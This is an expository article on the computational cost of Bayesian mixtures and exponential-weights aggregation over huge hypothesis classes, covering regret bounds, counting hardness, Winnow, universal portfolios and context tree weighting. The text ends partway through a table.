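# The computational cost of Bayesian mixtures and expert aggregation over very large hypothesis classes

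## Averaging over many hypotheses, and what it costs

Bayesian mixtures and expert aggregation predict a sequence of events using many candidate predictors when nobody knows in advance which ones are good. Both methods keep every candidate, give each a weight, reduce the weights of those that predict badly, and forecast with the weighted average. The Bayesian version applies to candidates that state probabilities. Expert aggregation extends the scheme to other kinds of loss and to data that an opponent may choose. Computer scientists developed it around 1990, and its standard algorithm is called exponential weights, Hedge or multiplicative weights.

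Averaging over many hypotheses is attractive because the extra error, or regret, grows only with log N, where N is the number of candidates, so a modeller can include a great many at little risk. But the plain algorithm updates N weights after every observation, so its running time scales with N. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) notes this contrast between regret and computation. In many problems where people would like to average, N is exponential in the size of the problem, or infinite. For some of these classes, rearranging the sum gives the exact average quickly. For others, a single search for the best-fitting candidate can replace the average. For still others, complexity theory gives good reason to expect that no fast method exists.

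### The Bayesian mixture

A hypothesis is a rule that takes the observations so far and assigns a probability to each possible next observation. Its log loss on an observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that observation, so the loss is 0.22 if the probability was 0.8 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. If $h(x_1 \ldots x_T)$ is the product of the probabilities that hypothesis h assigned to T successive observations, then the total loss of h is $-\ln h(x_1 \ldots x_T)$. A learner's regret against h is the learner's total loss minus that of h. Regret without further qualification means regret against the best hypothesis in hindsight.

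Before any data arrive, each hypothesis receives a prior weight $\pi(h)$, and the prior weights sum to one. After t observations its unnormalised weight is the prior times the past likelihood, and the sum of all these weights is the normaliser:

$$Z_t = \sum_h \pi(h)\, h(x_1 \ldots x_t), \qquad Z_0 = 1.$$

The Bayesian mixture averages the forecasts of all hypotheses in proportion to their current weights. Writing the average out shows that the probability it gives to the next observation is $Z_{t+1}/Z_t$. Multiplied along the whole sequence, these ratios cancel except for the last numerator, and a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them:

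$$\frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\cdot\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\cdots\frac{Z_T}{Z_{T-1}} = Z_T \;\ge\; \pi(h)\, h(x_1 \ldots x_T).$$

Taking negative logarithms shows that the mixture's loss exceeds that of h by at most $-\ln \pi(h)$. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove this for a uniform prior over N hypotheses, where the bound is ln N, and call it arguably the simplest result in online learning. With a million hypotheses, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most 13.8, on any sequence of any length. The argument does not require a finite class, and the same guarantee holds for Solomonoff's mixture over all computer programs, which no computer can evaluate exactly.

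### Exponential weights

Often the candidates give recommendations, such as a route or a yes-or-no label, instead of probabilities, and each recommendation incurs a loss between 0 and 1. When an adversary may choose the losses, the candidates are usually called experts. The obvious strategy of copying whichever expert has done best so far can fail badly. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. If the learner breaks ties in favor of the first expert and the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the learner is wrong in every round, while each expert is wrong in only half of them.

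Exponential weights avoids this by shifting its trust gradually. Fix a learning rate η > 0 and start every expert at weight 1/N. Each round then has three steps:

1. Add up the weights to get the normaliser, and follow an expert drawn at random with probability equal to its weight divided by the normaliser.
2. Observe the loss of every expert.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss).

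When predictions are numbers that can be averaged, the learner may play their weighted average instead of drawing an expert at random. The prior can also be non-uniform. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017), for example, writes each weight as the prior times exp(−η × past loss). With log loss and η = 1, exp(−loss) is the likelihood, so the algorithm is again the Bayesian mixture.

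The regret proof follows the normaliser from both sides. Let $L_T(i)$ be the total loss of expert i, let $\hat L_T$ be the learner's expected total loss, and let $Z_T = \frac1N \sum_i e^{-\eta L_T(i)}$. In each round the ratio $Z_t/Z_{t-1}$ is the average of $e^{-\eta\,\text{loss}}$ under the learner's current probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, caps the logarithm of that average at −η times the learner's expected loss in the round, plus η²/8. Summing over T rounds bounds the normaliser from above. The best expert's own term, with total loss $L^*$, bounds it from below:

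$$-\eta L^* - \ln N \;\le\; \ln Z_T \;\le\; -\eta \hat L_T + \frac{T\eta^2}{8}.$$

Rearranging gives a regret of at most $\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$. The choice $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ balances the two terms, and the bound becomes

$$\hat L_T - L^* \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a cruder estimate and gets $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, which is twice as large. Setting the learning rate also requires knowing T. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) removes that requirement for convex losses by letting the learning rate fall over time, which increases the bound by a factor of √2.

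With T = 10,000 rounds and N = 1,000,000 experts, the learning rate is about 0.105 and the regret is at most about 263, or 0.026 per round. The naive method makes 10^10 weight updates, which take about ten seconds at a billion per second. If N is 10^12 instead, the regret bound rises only to about 372, since squaring N doubles its logarithm, but the number of updates rises to 10^16. At the same speed, the updates take 116 days, and storing the weights at eight bytes each takes eight terabytes.

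For some losses the regret bound is much better than √T. A loss is mixable when, for any weighting of the experts, there is one prediction whose loss under every outcome is at most −(1/η) times the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). The normaliser argument then works without the η²/8 term, and the regret is at most ln N / η however long the sequence. *Logistic Regression* (2018) credits this strategy to Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm. Square loss on the interval from −1 to 1 is mixable with η = 1/2, so the regret with a million experts is at most about 28. Each round still takes as much arithmetic as before.

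### Where enormous classes come from

A class of experts can be extremely large even when each expert has a short description. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, give the paths in a graph and the subsets of a ground set as typical examples. A shortest path between opposite corners of a 20-by-20 street grid takes 40 moves, each left or down, and there are about 1.4 × 10^11 such paths. There are 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 items out of 100. A sequence of 100 observations can be divided into consecutive segments in 2^99 ways, and each segment might follow its own statistics. The number of possible tree-shaped models grows similarly, and there is no limit to the number of programs.

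For subsets, at least, a better analysis could not remove the logarithm from Hedge's regret bound. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) proves that for subsets of m items out of d, Hedge with any learning rate has regret of order at least $\sqrt{T m \log(d/m)}$ on some sequence. Up to a constant factor, m log(d/m) is the logarithm of the number of subsets.

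### Realizable and agnostic data

In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly or generates them. The agnostic setting drops that assumption and compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the class, however poor. The difference is large even for a finite class of yes-or-no rules. If one of a million rules never errs, a learner can predict with the majority of the rules that have not yet erred. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the assumption, the bound over 10,000 rounds was 263 mistakes more than the best rule makes.

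Under log loss, the mixture's guarantee holds whether or not a hypothesis in the class generates the data. If one does, the expected total divergence between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most ln N. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true ones under the same assumption. Infra-Bayesian learners, whose hypotheses are sets of distributions, address the case where no single distribution in the class is right.

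A well-known reduction, described in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026), turns a learner for realizable data into an agnostic one. Suppose a base learner makes at most M mistakes whenever some hypothesis fits the data perfectly. The reduction creates one expert for every possible list of at most M rounds, and each expert runs the base learner but reverses its prediction in the listed rounds. One of these experts reproduces the best hypothesis's predictions exactly, so running Hedge over all of them for T rounds gives regret of order $\sqrt{MT\log T}$, even if the original class was infinite. With M = 5 and T = 10,000, there are about 8 × 10^17 experts. The best possible base learner, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, is also hard to run. It makes at most as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension of the class,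 which is the number an adversary can force on any learner. But running it requires computing that dimension repeatedly for subclasses, and even approximating the dimension within a constant factor is intractable in general.

### Predictions that no hypothesis makes

An equal mixture of two coin models, one giving heads a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, forecasts 0.5, which neither model would give. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always predicts with a member of the class, and improper otherwise. Exponential weights is improper when it averages the experts' predictions and proper when it draws one expert at random. Improper prediction can bring stability, and *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers* (Freund, Mansour and Schapire, 2004) shows that a weighted average of classifiers is much more stable than the single classifier with the lowest training error.

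Averaging over hypotheses can also reduce the achievable regret. In online logistic regression, each hypothesis is a vector of d coefficients, with Euclidean norm at most B, that gives the probability of a yes-or-no label for each input. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, recall that once B grows at least as fast as log n, any proper learner, which must predict with a single vector in each round, can incur regret of order √n over n rounds, whereas a mixture over all the vectors has regret of order d log(Bn).

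### Three different computational tasks

"Computing the mixture" can mean several things, which differ greatly in difficulty. The most demanding is computing the normaliser or the averaged forecast exactly. For yes-or-no rules with a uniform prior, where one error removes a rule, the normaliser is the fraction of rules consistent with the data, so computing it exactly amounts to counting those rules. Sometimes a formula makes exact computation easy. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which averages over every possible bias of a coin. With a suitable prior, this average over uncountably many hypotheses reduces to (number of ones + 1/2) / (number of tosses + 1), which takes only two counters to compute.

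Posterior sampling requires less than averaging because it only draws one hypothesis, with probability proportional to its weight. The randomised form of exponential weights needs one such draw per round. Many samplers move step by step from one hypothesis to another and use only the ratio of their weights, in which the normaliser cancels. Their running time depends on how many steps the walk needs before its position follows the target distribution.

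The weakest requirement is to predict nearly as well as the mixture, by any method. A proof that the mixture is hard to evaluate exactly does not rule this out, because a fast method with similar regret need not average over hypotheses.

Logistic regression shows sampling and substitution in competition. Di Gennaro and colleagues cannot compute the normaliser, so they sample. A Gaussian prior gives the posterior a single well-shaped peak, and their sampler starts each round from the previous round's draws. They average the forecasts of the sampled vectors and then move the result slightly away from 0 and 1, since log loss punishes a false certainty without limit. AIOLI, the method of *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020), avoids the mixture by fitting a quadratic approximation to the loss with an added correction term. Di Gennaro and colleagues compare the worst-case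 orders of growth, treating d as a constant in the running times:

| Method | Regret | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent (proper) | B√n | n |
| Online Newton step (proper) | d e^B log n | n |
| AIOLI (improper, no mixture) | dB log n | nB² |
| Exponential weights, uniform prior | d log(Bn) | B^18 n^37 |
| Exponential weights, Gaussian prior | d log(Bn) | B³n⁵ |

For B = 10 and n = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the uniform-prior mixture takes 10^129 steps, the Gaussian one 10^18, and AIOLI 10^5. The 2026 improvement is enormous, but the running time it guarantees in the worst case is still impractical. AIOLI is much faster, but its regret grows in proportion to B, while the mixture's grows with log B.

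### The ERM oracle

Much of the theory of large classes replaces averaging over hypotheses with searching among them. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the hypothesis with the least total loss on a given data set. An ERM oracle is a subroutine that does this and counts as a single step, whatever the size of the class. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when oracle calls are counted this way. This convention separates the computation needed for learning from the computation needed for searching, and it suits problems for which good search software already exists.

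The oracle model also assumes away much of the practical difficulty. Shortest-path algorithms find the best route through a road network quickly, but finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisy labels is NP-hard in high dimension. The oracle returns an exact minimiser, which practical optimisers often cannot guarantee. It must also accept data sets that never occurred. Buzaglo and Hazan's algorithm, for example, adds random noise to the record before every search, so they let the learner give each past example an arbitrary positive or negative weight. Other work assumes less. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) includes a restricted oracle that accepts only examples the learner has seen, and Attias and colleagues use one that only decides whether any hypothesis fits a data set perfectly.

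Even a perfect oracle returns only the leading hypothesis, while the normaliser also depends on how many others are close behind. For ordinary statistical learning from random examples, the leader is enough, and about log N examples suffice for N hypotheses. Hazan and Koren prove that, against an adversary, a learner with an oracle still needs time of order √N when the experts have no structure. Buzaglo and Hazan show that one oracle call per round suffices for yes-or-no prediction when the inputs are random and only the losses are adversarial.

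## Averages that are as hard as counting: monotone disjunctions

An exact average over yes-or-no rules requires counting the rules that fit the data, and that count can be intractable even for very simple rules. Suppose each hypothesis is a subset S of n variables, numbered 1 to n. In each round the learner sees a pair {i, j}, which S labels 1 if S contains at least one of i and j, and 0 otherwise. These 2^n rules are called monotone disjunctions because each is an "or" of variables with no negations.

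Suppose every label so far has been 1. The surviving hypotheses are the sets S that meet every pair seen. If membership in S counts as "true", each pair {i, j} becomes the clause "i or j", and the survivors are exactly the assignments that satisfy every clause. Together, these clauses form a monotone 2-SAT formula. The normaliser is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, and the mixture's probability that the next label is 1 is the fraction of survivors that also meet the next pair.

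With four variables there are 16 hypotheses. The pair {1, 2} eliminates the four sets that contain neither 1 nor 2. The pair {2, 3} then eliminates {1} and {1, 4}, and {3, 4} eliminates {2} and {1, 2}.

| Pair, labelled 1 | Hypotheses left | Mixture's forecast for the label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 12 of 16 | 12/16 = 3/4 |
| {2, 3} | 10 | 10/12 = 5/6 |
| {3, 4} | 8 | 8/10 = 4/5 |

The three forecasts multiply to 1/2, which is 8/16. The same works for any formula: present its clauses as pairs with the label 1, multiply the mixture's forecasts together, multiply by 2^n, and the result is the number of satisfying assignments. A fast program for the exact forecasts would therefore be a fast program for counting. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that this count is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method for it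 would imply P = NP. Yet finding a single satisfying assignment is trivial, since making every variable true always works. (Counting the perfect matchings of a graph, which comes up later with permutations, has the same character.)

### Predicting without the average

A learner that ignores the mixture can predict these labels with almost no computation. It keeps one set of variables, which starts as all n, and predicts 1 whenever the set contains at least one variable of the pair. If it predicts 1 and the label is 0, neither variable of the pair is in the true S, so the learner deletes both. The set therefore always contains S, and a prediction of 0 is never wrong. Every mistake removes at least one variable, so this elimination algorithm makes at most n mistakes. A majority vote over all surviving hypotheses has the same guarantee, but taking the vote exactly means comparing two very large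 counts, the number of hypotheses that predict 1 and the number that predict 0.

The learner can also state probabilities, giving the label 1 probability T/(T+1) when its set meets the pair and 0 otherwise. Each mistake then adds ln(T+1) to its log loss and each correct forecast adds at most 1/T, so its total is at most n ln(T+1) + 1, compared with at most n ln 2 for the mixture. With 100 variables and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are 922 and 69, or 0.09 and 0.007 per round. The exact average gives a smaller bound, but the learner can still get a vanishing loss per round without computing it.

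When the true S is small, Winnow, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, is a better fast method. It starts each variable with a weight of 1 and predicts 1 if the weights of the variables present in the input add up to at least a threshold θ. After wrongly predicting 1, it divides the weights of the variables present by a factor α. After wrongly predicting 0, it multiplies them by α. These updates are multiplicative, like those of exponential weights, but Winnow makes them only after mistakes. Khardon, Roth and Servedio (2011), in *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms*, give a mistake bound that equals 2 + 3k(1 + log₂ N) when S has k members, α = 2 and θ is the number of variables N. With 1,000 variables of which five matter, Winnow makes at most 166 mistakes and elimination at most 1,000.

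### Winnow over all monomials

Winnow's mistake bound is logarithmic in the number of variables, N, so it stays small even when N is very large. A monomial is an "and" of basic variables, such as "1 and 3 and 4", and an "or" of monomials is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Khardon and colleagues describe the efficient learning of DNF formulas as one of the main open problems in learning theory. If Winnow treats every non-empty monomial over n basic variables as a variable of its own, N is 2^n − 1, and the mistake bound for a formula with k monomials is about 3k(n+1). For n = 100 and k = 5, the bound is roughly 1,500 mistakes, but Winnow would have to maintain about 10^30 weights.

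Some shortcut might have produced Winnow's predictions without storing the weights. Khardon and colleagues prove that no fast one exists unless every #P problem has a polynomial-time solution. Their proof makes Winnow count the satisfying assignments of a monotone 2-SAT formula:

1. Match each truth assignment to the monomial made of the variables that it sets to true.
2. For each clause "i or j", present an input in which i and j are absent and the formula's other variables are present, with the label 0. Repeat it many times.
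3. A monomial is true on this input only if it contains neither i nor j, which means that its assignment violates the clause. Winnow divides the weights of these monomials again and again until they are negligible. It leaves all the others at 1.

After all the clauses have been processed, the total weight of the monomials is within 1/2 of the number of satisfying assignments. Extra variables that do not appear in the formula cause Winnow to make the mistakes that trigger its weight updates. Further examples then adjust the total so that, for any chosen K, the final prediction is 1 exactly when the count is at least K. Binary search over K recovers the count.

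Winnow multiplies and divides its weights, whereas the Perceptron, an older algorithm, adds the input vector to its weights or subtracts it after each mistake. Its weight vector is therefore always a signed sum of past inputs, and to predict it needs only the inner product of the new input with each of them. When the features are all monomials, including the empty one, which is always true, this inner product is the number of monomials true in both inputs. That number is 2^k, where k is the number of basic variables true in both. For example, if only variables 1 and 4 are true in both inputs, they have four true monomials in common: the empty one, "1", "4" and "1 and 4". This shortcut, called a kernel, lets the Perceptron run over 2^n features in time polynomial in n and the number of rounds.

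The drawback is that the Perceptron can make exponentially many mistakes. Khardon and colleagues show this with a target that is a single monomial, the "and" of all n variables. The Perceptron is first trained on an input with no variables present, labelled 0, and then on one with all of them present, labelled 1, after which every non-empty monomial has weight 1. Next come e^(n/9600) inputs, all labelled 0, each with n/20 variables present and no two sharing more than n/80. Most monomials that are true on each new input are false on all the earlier ones in this sequence, so their weights are still 1 and the Perceptron wrongly predicts 1 every time. It can also fail on random inputs: for a suitable distribution, after training on any polynomial number of them, it has an error rate of at least 49 percent with probability at least 1/16. The mistake bound is purely asymptotic, however, because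 the constant 9600 means that the proven number of mistakes exceeds n only above about 112,000 variables.

The additive algorithm therefore runs fast but can learn very slowly, while the multiplicative one learns quickly but is intractable to simulate. For plain disjunctions, elimination both runs fast and learns quickly. For DNF formulas, the hardness proof covers only the simulation of Winnow, so it does not rule out some other fast learner.

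### Inference in Bayesian networks

The counting argument also applies to Bayesian networks, collections of random variables in which each depends directly on a few others. A network can encode a formula using a fair coin for each of the n variables, a node that computes the "or" of each clause, and "and" nodes that combine the clauses. The probability that the last node is true is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so exact inference is #P-hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, and Dan Roth later showed that it is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

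Approximating a conditional probability can be hard too. Let F be any formula, now with negations allowed, so that even finding a satisfying assignment is difficult. Add a variable z and build a network whose last node is true in two cases: z is true and F holds, or z is false and all of F's variables are true. Exactly one assignment satisfies the second case, so the probability of z given that the last node is true is 0 if F is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise. Any method that estimates this probability to within less than 1/4 therefore decides whether F is satisfiable. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference of this kind is NP-hard.

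### Counting by sampling

For disjunctions, a learner may not need exact forecasts. If it could draw surviving sets at random, it could estimate the forecast for the next pair as the share of its draws that meet that pair. The product of these estimates over all rounds approximates the normaliser. The method is accurate because at least 3/4 of the surviving sets always meet the next pair {i, j}. Adding i, j, or both to a surviving set that misses the pair gives three different surviving sets that meet it, and no other starting set leads to any of these three. With 100 pairs, about 3,300 draws per pair are enough to estimate the normaliser with a standard error of 10 percent.

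An algorithm that can count can also sample. In the four-variable example, five of the eight survivors contain variable 1, so the algorithm includes variable 1 with probability 5/8 and then treats the remaining variables in the same way. In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Valiant and Vijay Vazirani established this equivalence between approximate counting and approximate sampling for the broad family of self-reducible problems, in which fixing one part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

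Whether a fast sampler exists can be studied on a graph whose vertices are the variables and whose edges are the observed pairs. If S meets every pair, no edge has both ends outside S, so the variables outside S form an independent set. Counting survivors is therefore the same as counting independent sets. *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Sly, 2010) recalls that exact counting is #P-hard even when each vertex has at most three edges. For approximate counting, Dror Weitz found a polynomial-time algorithm that works when each vertex has at most five edges. Sly proved that no such algorithm exists when the limit is six or more, unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

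The change between five and six comes from a formula. The hard-core model of statistical physics gives an independent set with m members a weight of λ^m, which corresponds to a prior that puts each variable in S independently with probability 1/(1+λ). The uniform prior is λ = 1. If each vertex has at most d edges, approximate counting becomes hard once λ exceeds

$$\lambda_c(d) = \frac{(d-1)^{d-1}}{(d-2)^d},$$

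which is 1.05 for d = 5 and 0.76 for d = 6. Sly's proof covered values of λ just above the threshold, along with the case λ = 1. *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs* (2012) and *Inapproximability of the Partition Function for the Antiferromagnetic Ising and Hard-Core Models* (2012) extended it to every larger λ. Since λ_c(3) = 4, a prior that includes each variable with probability below 1/5 makes the mixture hard to approximate even when each variable occurs in only three pairs. A preference for small sets, which statisticians often want, is thus what makes the average harder.

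The usual sampler, Glauber dynamics, repeatedly picks a random vertex and redraws whether it belongs to the independent set. On a graph whose edges all run between a left half and a right half, independent sets above the threshold typically take most of their members from one half. The sampler has to pass through balanced sets to get from one side to the other, and it is slow because these are an exponentially small share of the total. Sly points out that a slow sampler alone does not prove that a problem is hard, since this kind of sampler is also slow on a related model from physics that has a different, fast algorithm. His proof replaces each vertex of an arbitrary graph with a copy of such a two-sided graph, and links the copies so that neighbours strongly favour opposite sides. A random independent set then gives a way to split the original graph that cuts the most edges, and finding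 such a split is NP-hard.

Ju, Liu and Yin (2026) show in *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* that at λ = (1+δ)λ_c(d), with δ small, the worst-case running time of Glauber dynamics on n vertices is exp(Θ(nδ²/d)) times a power of n. This is polynomial when δ is at most of order √(d log n / n). They also show that, for a wide range of δ, any sampling or counting method that improved the exponent nδ²/d by a fixed power would give a correspondingly faster algorithm for general satisfiability. They mention recent preprints that announce exact counting for formulas of linear size in time 2^(O(n/√log n)), somewhat faster than trying all assignments, but treat these results as unconfirmed.

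Sly's result also limits how accurately a learner can efficiently approximate forecasts. If a learner could compute each of T forecasts to within a small fraction of 1/T, their product would approximate the count. Coarse forecasts are easy to compute when every label is 1, because the mixture's forecast then always lies between 3/4 and 1. The hardness proofs start from these data, on which the elimination algorithm makes no mistakes.

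### Universal portfolios

Sampling does work for some infinite classes. Thomas Cover's *Universal Portfolios* averages over constant rebalanced portfolios, which are investment strategies that divide wealth among d assets in fixed proportions and trade at the end of each day to restore them. Kalai and Vempala's *Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios* (2002) illustrates the strength of rebalancing with two stocks, one of constant price and one that alternately halves and doubles. Holding either stock at most doubles the money. Rebalancing to half and half multiplies wealth by 3/4 and 3/2 on alternate days, so it grows by a factor of 9/8 every two days and about 360 over 100 days.

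A portfolio's wealth after t days is a product of daily factors, just as a hypothesis's likelihood is a product of probabilities, and its loss on a day is the negative logarithm of that day's factor. Cover's portfolio for the next day is the average of all constant rebalanced portfolios, weighted by the wealth each would have earned so far:

$$u_t = \frac{\int v\, P_t(v)\,dv}{\int P_t(v)\,dv}.$$

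Cover's portfolio is the Bayesian mixture with a uniform prior over the possible proportions. It is equivalent to spreading the initial money evenly over all the strategies and leaving it there. The ln N regret bound is useless for a continuum of hypotheses, but a finite bound follows from considering portfolios close to the best one. With d assets and T trading days, consider all portfolios formed by mixing the best portfolio with an arbitrary one that gets a share of 1/(T+1). These occupy a fraction (T+1)^−(d−1) of all portfolios, and each keeps at least 1/e of the best one's wealth over the T days. Cover's regret is therefore at most (d−1) ln(T+1) + 1, and a sharper argument removes the 1. The order d log T is the best possible. The bound is still a weak guarantee of wealth. For ten assets over 5,000 trading days, it allows final wealth to be smaller than that of the best portfolio by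 a factor of 10^33.

Nobody knows a way to evaluate the integrals quickly and exactly. Sampling portfolios uniformly does not help, because the fraction that performs well can be as small as 1/T^(d−1), so finding one can take about T^(d−1) draws. Kalai and Vempala use a random walk on a fine grid to draw portfolios with probability proportional to their past wealth. Each step proposes to shift a small amount of weight between one randomly chosen asset and the last asset. The walk always accepts a shift to a portfolio with higher past wealth, and accepts a shift to a worse one with probability equal to the ratio of the new portfolio's past wealth to the current one's. Averaging the end points of many such walks approximates Cover's portfolio.

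The walk reaches its target distribution quickly because the logarithm of past wealth is a concave function of the proportions, so the distribution has a single peak and no bottleneck like the one that separates left-leaning from right-leaning independent sets. Near the boundary, where some asset gets almost nothing, wealth can change sharply within one grid cell, so Kalai and Vempala shrink the region slightly and damp the function at one edge.

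"Quickly" here means in polynomial time. Their theorem requires about T²(d+T) samples a day, a number of steps per sample that grows with the square of the grid's fineness, and time dT to evaluate each step. Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard (2022), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection*, calculate a total of d⁴T⁵(T+d)⁹ operations a day, which is about 10^46 for ten assets and 1,000 days. They expect newer samplers to reduce the running time but to leave its dependence on T prohibitive.

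### Faster portfolio methods

The alternatives avoid sampling. Simple gradient methods need little computation per round, but their guarantees assume a limit on how steeply the loss can change. That steepness can exceed any limit when a portfolio holds almost none of the day's only successful asset. The methods below need no such assumption. Jézéquel and colleagues compare them, omitting constants in the regret and logarithmic factors in the running time, and assuming that T is at least d.

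| Method | Regret | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Portfolios, by sampling | d log T | d⁴T¹⁴ |
| Soft-Bayes | √(dT log d) | d |
| Ada-BARRONS | d² log⁴ T | d^2.5 T |
| BISONS | d² log² T | polynomial in d |
| AdaMix+DONS | d² log⁵ T | d³ |
| VB-FTRL | d log T | d²T |

Ada-BARRONS, introduced in Luo, Wei and Zheng's *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (2018), was the first method with regret polylogarithmic in T that did not build on Cover's average. Its bound and those of its successors improve on √T only over very long horizons. Ignoring constants, the BISONS bound for ten assets falls below the Soft-Bayes bound only after about 40 million rounds.

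VB-FTRL, the method of Jézéquel and colleagues, has the same regret as Cover's method up to a constant factor, except that log T becomes log(T+d). In each round it minimises the past loss plus a penalty that depends on the curvature of that loss. The penalty comes from approximating Cover's mixture. Cover's weighting minimises an objective over all probability distributions on portfolios, and VB-FTRL approximately solves the same problem using only truncated Gaussian distributions, so it tracks both the location and the width of the peak. A simpler method without the curvature penalty can have regret exponential in d, although some had conjectured that it was optimal. VB-FTRL needs only about log T steps of Newton's method per round, and Jézéquel and colleagues say that a personal computer can run it with thousands of assets and rounds.

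No method yet combines Cover's regret with computation per round that does not grow with T. In *Universal Dynamic Portfolios*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) single out two algorithms as the best compromises: VB-FTRL, which has lower regret, and AdaMix+DONS, whose computation per round grows only with log² T. In *Regret Lower Bound for Online Learning of Quantum States with Logarithmic Loss*, Li and Tseng (2026) write that portfolio selection with optimal regret and computation has been an open problem for more than three decades, and that VB-FTRL is "perhaps" the best algorithm known. They study a generalisation in which a quantum state, described by a d-by-d matrix, replaces the portfolio. Exponential weights has regret of order d² log T in this setting, but no explicit implementation of it has been published. A quantum version of VB-FTRL nearly matches that regret, in time per round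 that is polynomial in d and proportional to T. Li and Tseng prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of order log T with a smaller power of d.

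## Context tree weighting: an exact average over all tree-shaped models

Context tree weighting (CTW) predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols just before it. It computes an exact average over its model class quickly, even when the class contains 10^181 tree shapes. By contrast, disjunctions have no fast exact average unless P = NP, and portfolios need sampling or approximation. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens designed CTW for data compression, where better forecasts give shorter files, and described it in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (1995).

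### Memory of varying length

A Markov chain of order D predicts the next bit from the last D bits, so it needs a separate probability for each of the 2^D possible pasts. Many of these may be redundant. In an example from Willems and colleagues, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 whenever the last bit was 1, whatever came earlier. If the last bit was 0, the probability also depends on the bit before it, and is 0.3 after the bits 10 and 0.5 after 00. Three probabilities describe this source, while a general chain of order two has four.

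A tree can represent such a model. The root branches on the last bit, the next level branches on the bit before that, and a branch ends as soon as earlier bits make no difference. Each leaf holds one probability, and the string of recent bits that leads to it is its context, so the leaves in the example are 1, 10 and 00. The reduction in the number of probabilities grows with the length of the memory. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a chain over three symbols that sometimes depends on the last five. Its tree has 13 leaves and 26 free probabilities, compared with 486 for a general chain of order five.

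Usually nobody knows the right tree in advance. A tree of depth at most D+1 is either a single leaf or a root with any two subtrees of depth at most D. The number c(D) of trees of depth at most D therefore satisfies c(D+1) = c(D)² + 1. It is 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for D from 0 to 5, and about 1.4 × 10^181 for D = 10.

### The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator

Suppose first that the tree is known. The bits that followed a given leaf's context then behave like tosses of one coin with unknown bias θ, the probability of a 1. The learner can therefore use the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) average over all possible biases at each leaf. If a zeros and b ones have followed the context, their probability under the average is

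$$KT(a,b) = \int_0^1 \frac{(1-\theta)^a\,\theta^b}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}\,d\theta .$$

The two-counter formula gives the same forecasts without the integral. After a zeros and b ones, it gives the next bit probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) of being a 1. For example, starting with both counters at zero, it gives four zeros in a row the probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 = 0.273.

In compression, it is natural to measure log loss in bits. An event with forecast probability p adds a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, which is the natural-log loss divided by 0.69. Willems and colleagues prove that on any n tosses the KT estimator loses at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than the best fixed bias. The KT estimator's prior puts extra weight on biases near 0 and 1, which helps with nearly deterministic contexts. On a run of 10,000 zeros, the KT estimator loses 7.5 bits, while a uniform prior, which gives Laplace's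 rule (b + 1)/(a + b + 2), loses 13.3 bits.

### The recursion

CTW keeps counts for every context of length at most D. These contexts are the nodes of a full binary tree, and for a context s, the strings 0s and 1s extend it by one earlier bit. Each node then gets a value P(s). At depth D the value is just KT(a_s, b_s), where a_s and b_s count the zeros and ones that followed s. At every other node it is

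$$P(s) = \tfrac12\, KT(a_s,b_s) + \tfrac12\, P(0s)\,P(1s).$$

The first term treats s as a leaf. The second looks one bit further back and lets the two longer contexts have separate statistics.

When D = 1 and the sequence 01010101 is preceded by a 1, every 0 follows a 1 and every 1 follows a 0.

| Node | Zeros | Ones | KT probability | Cost in bits |
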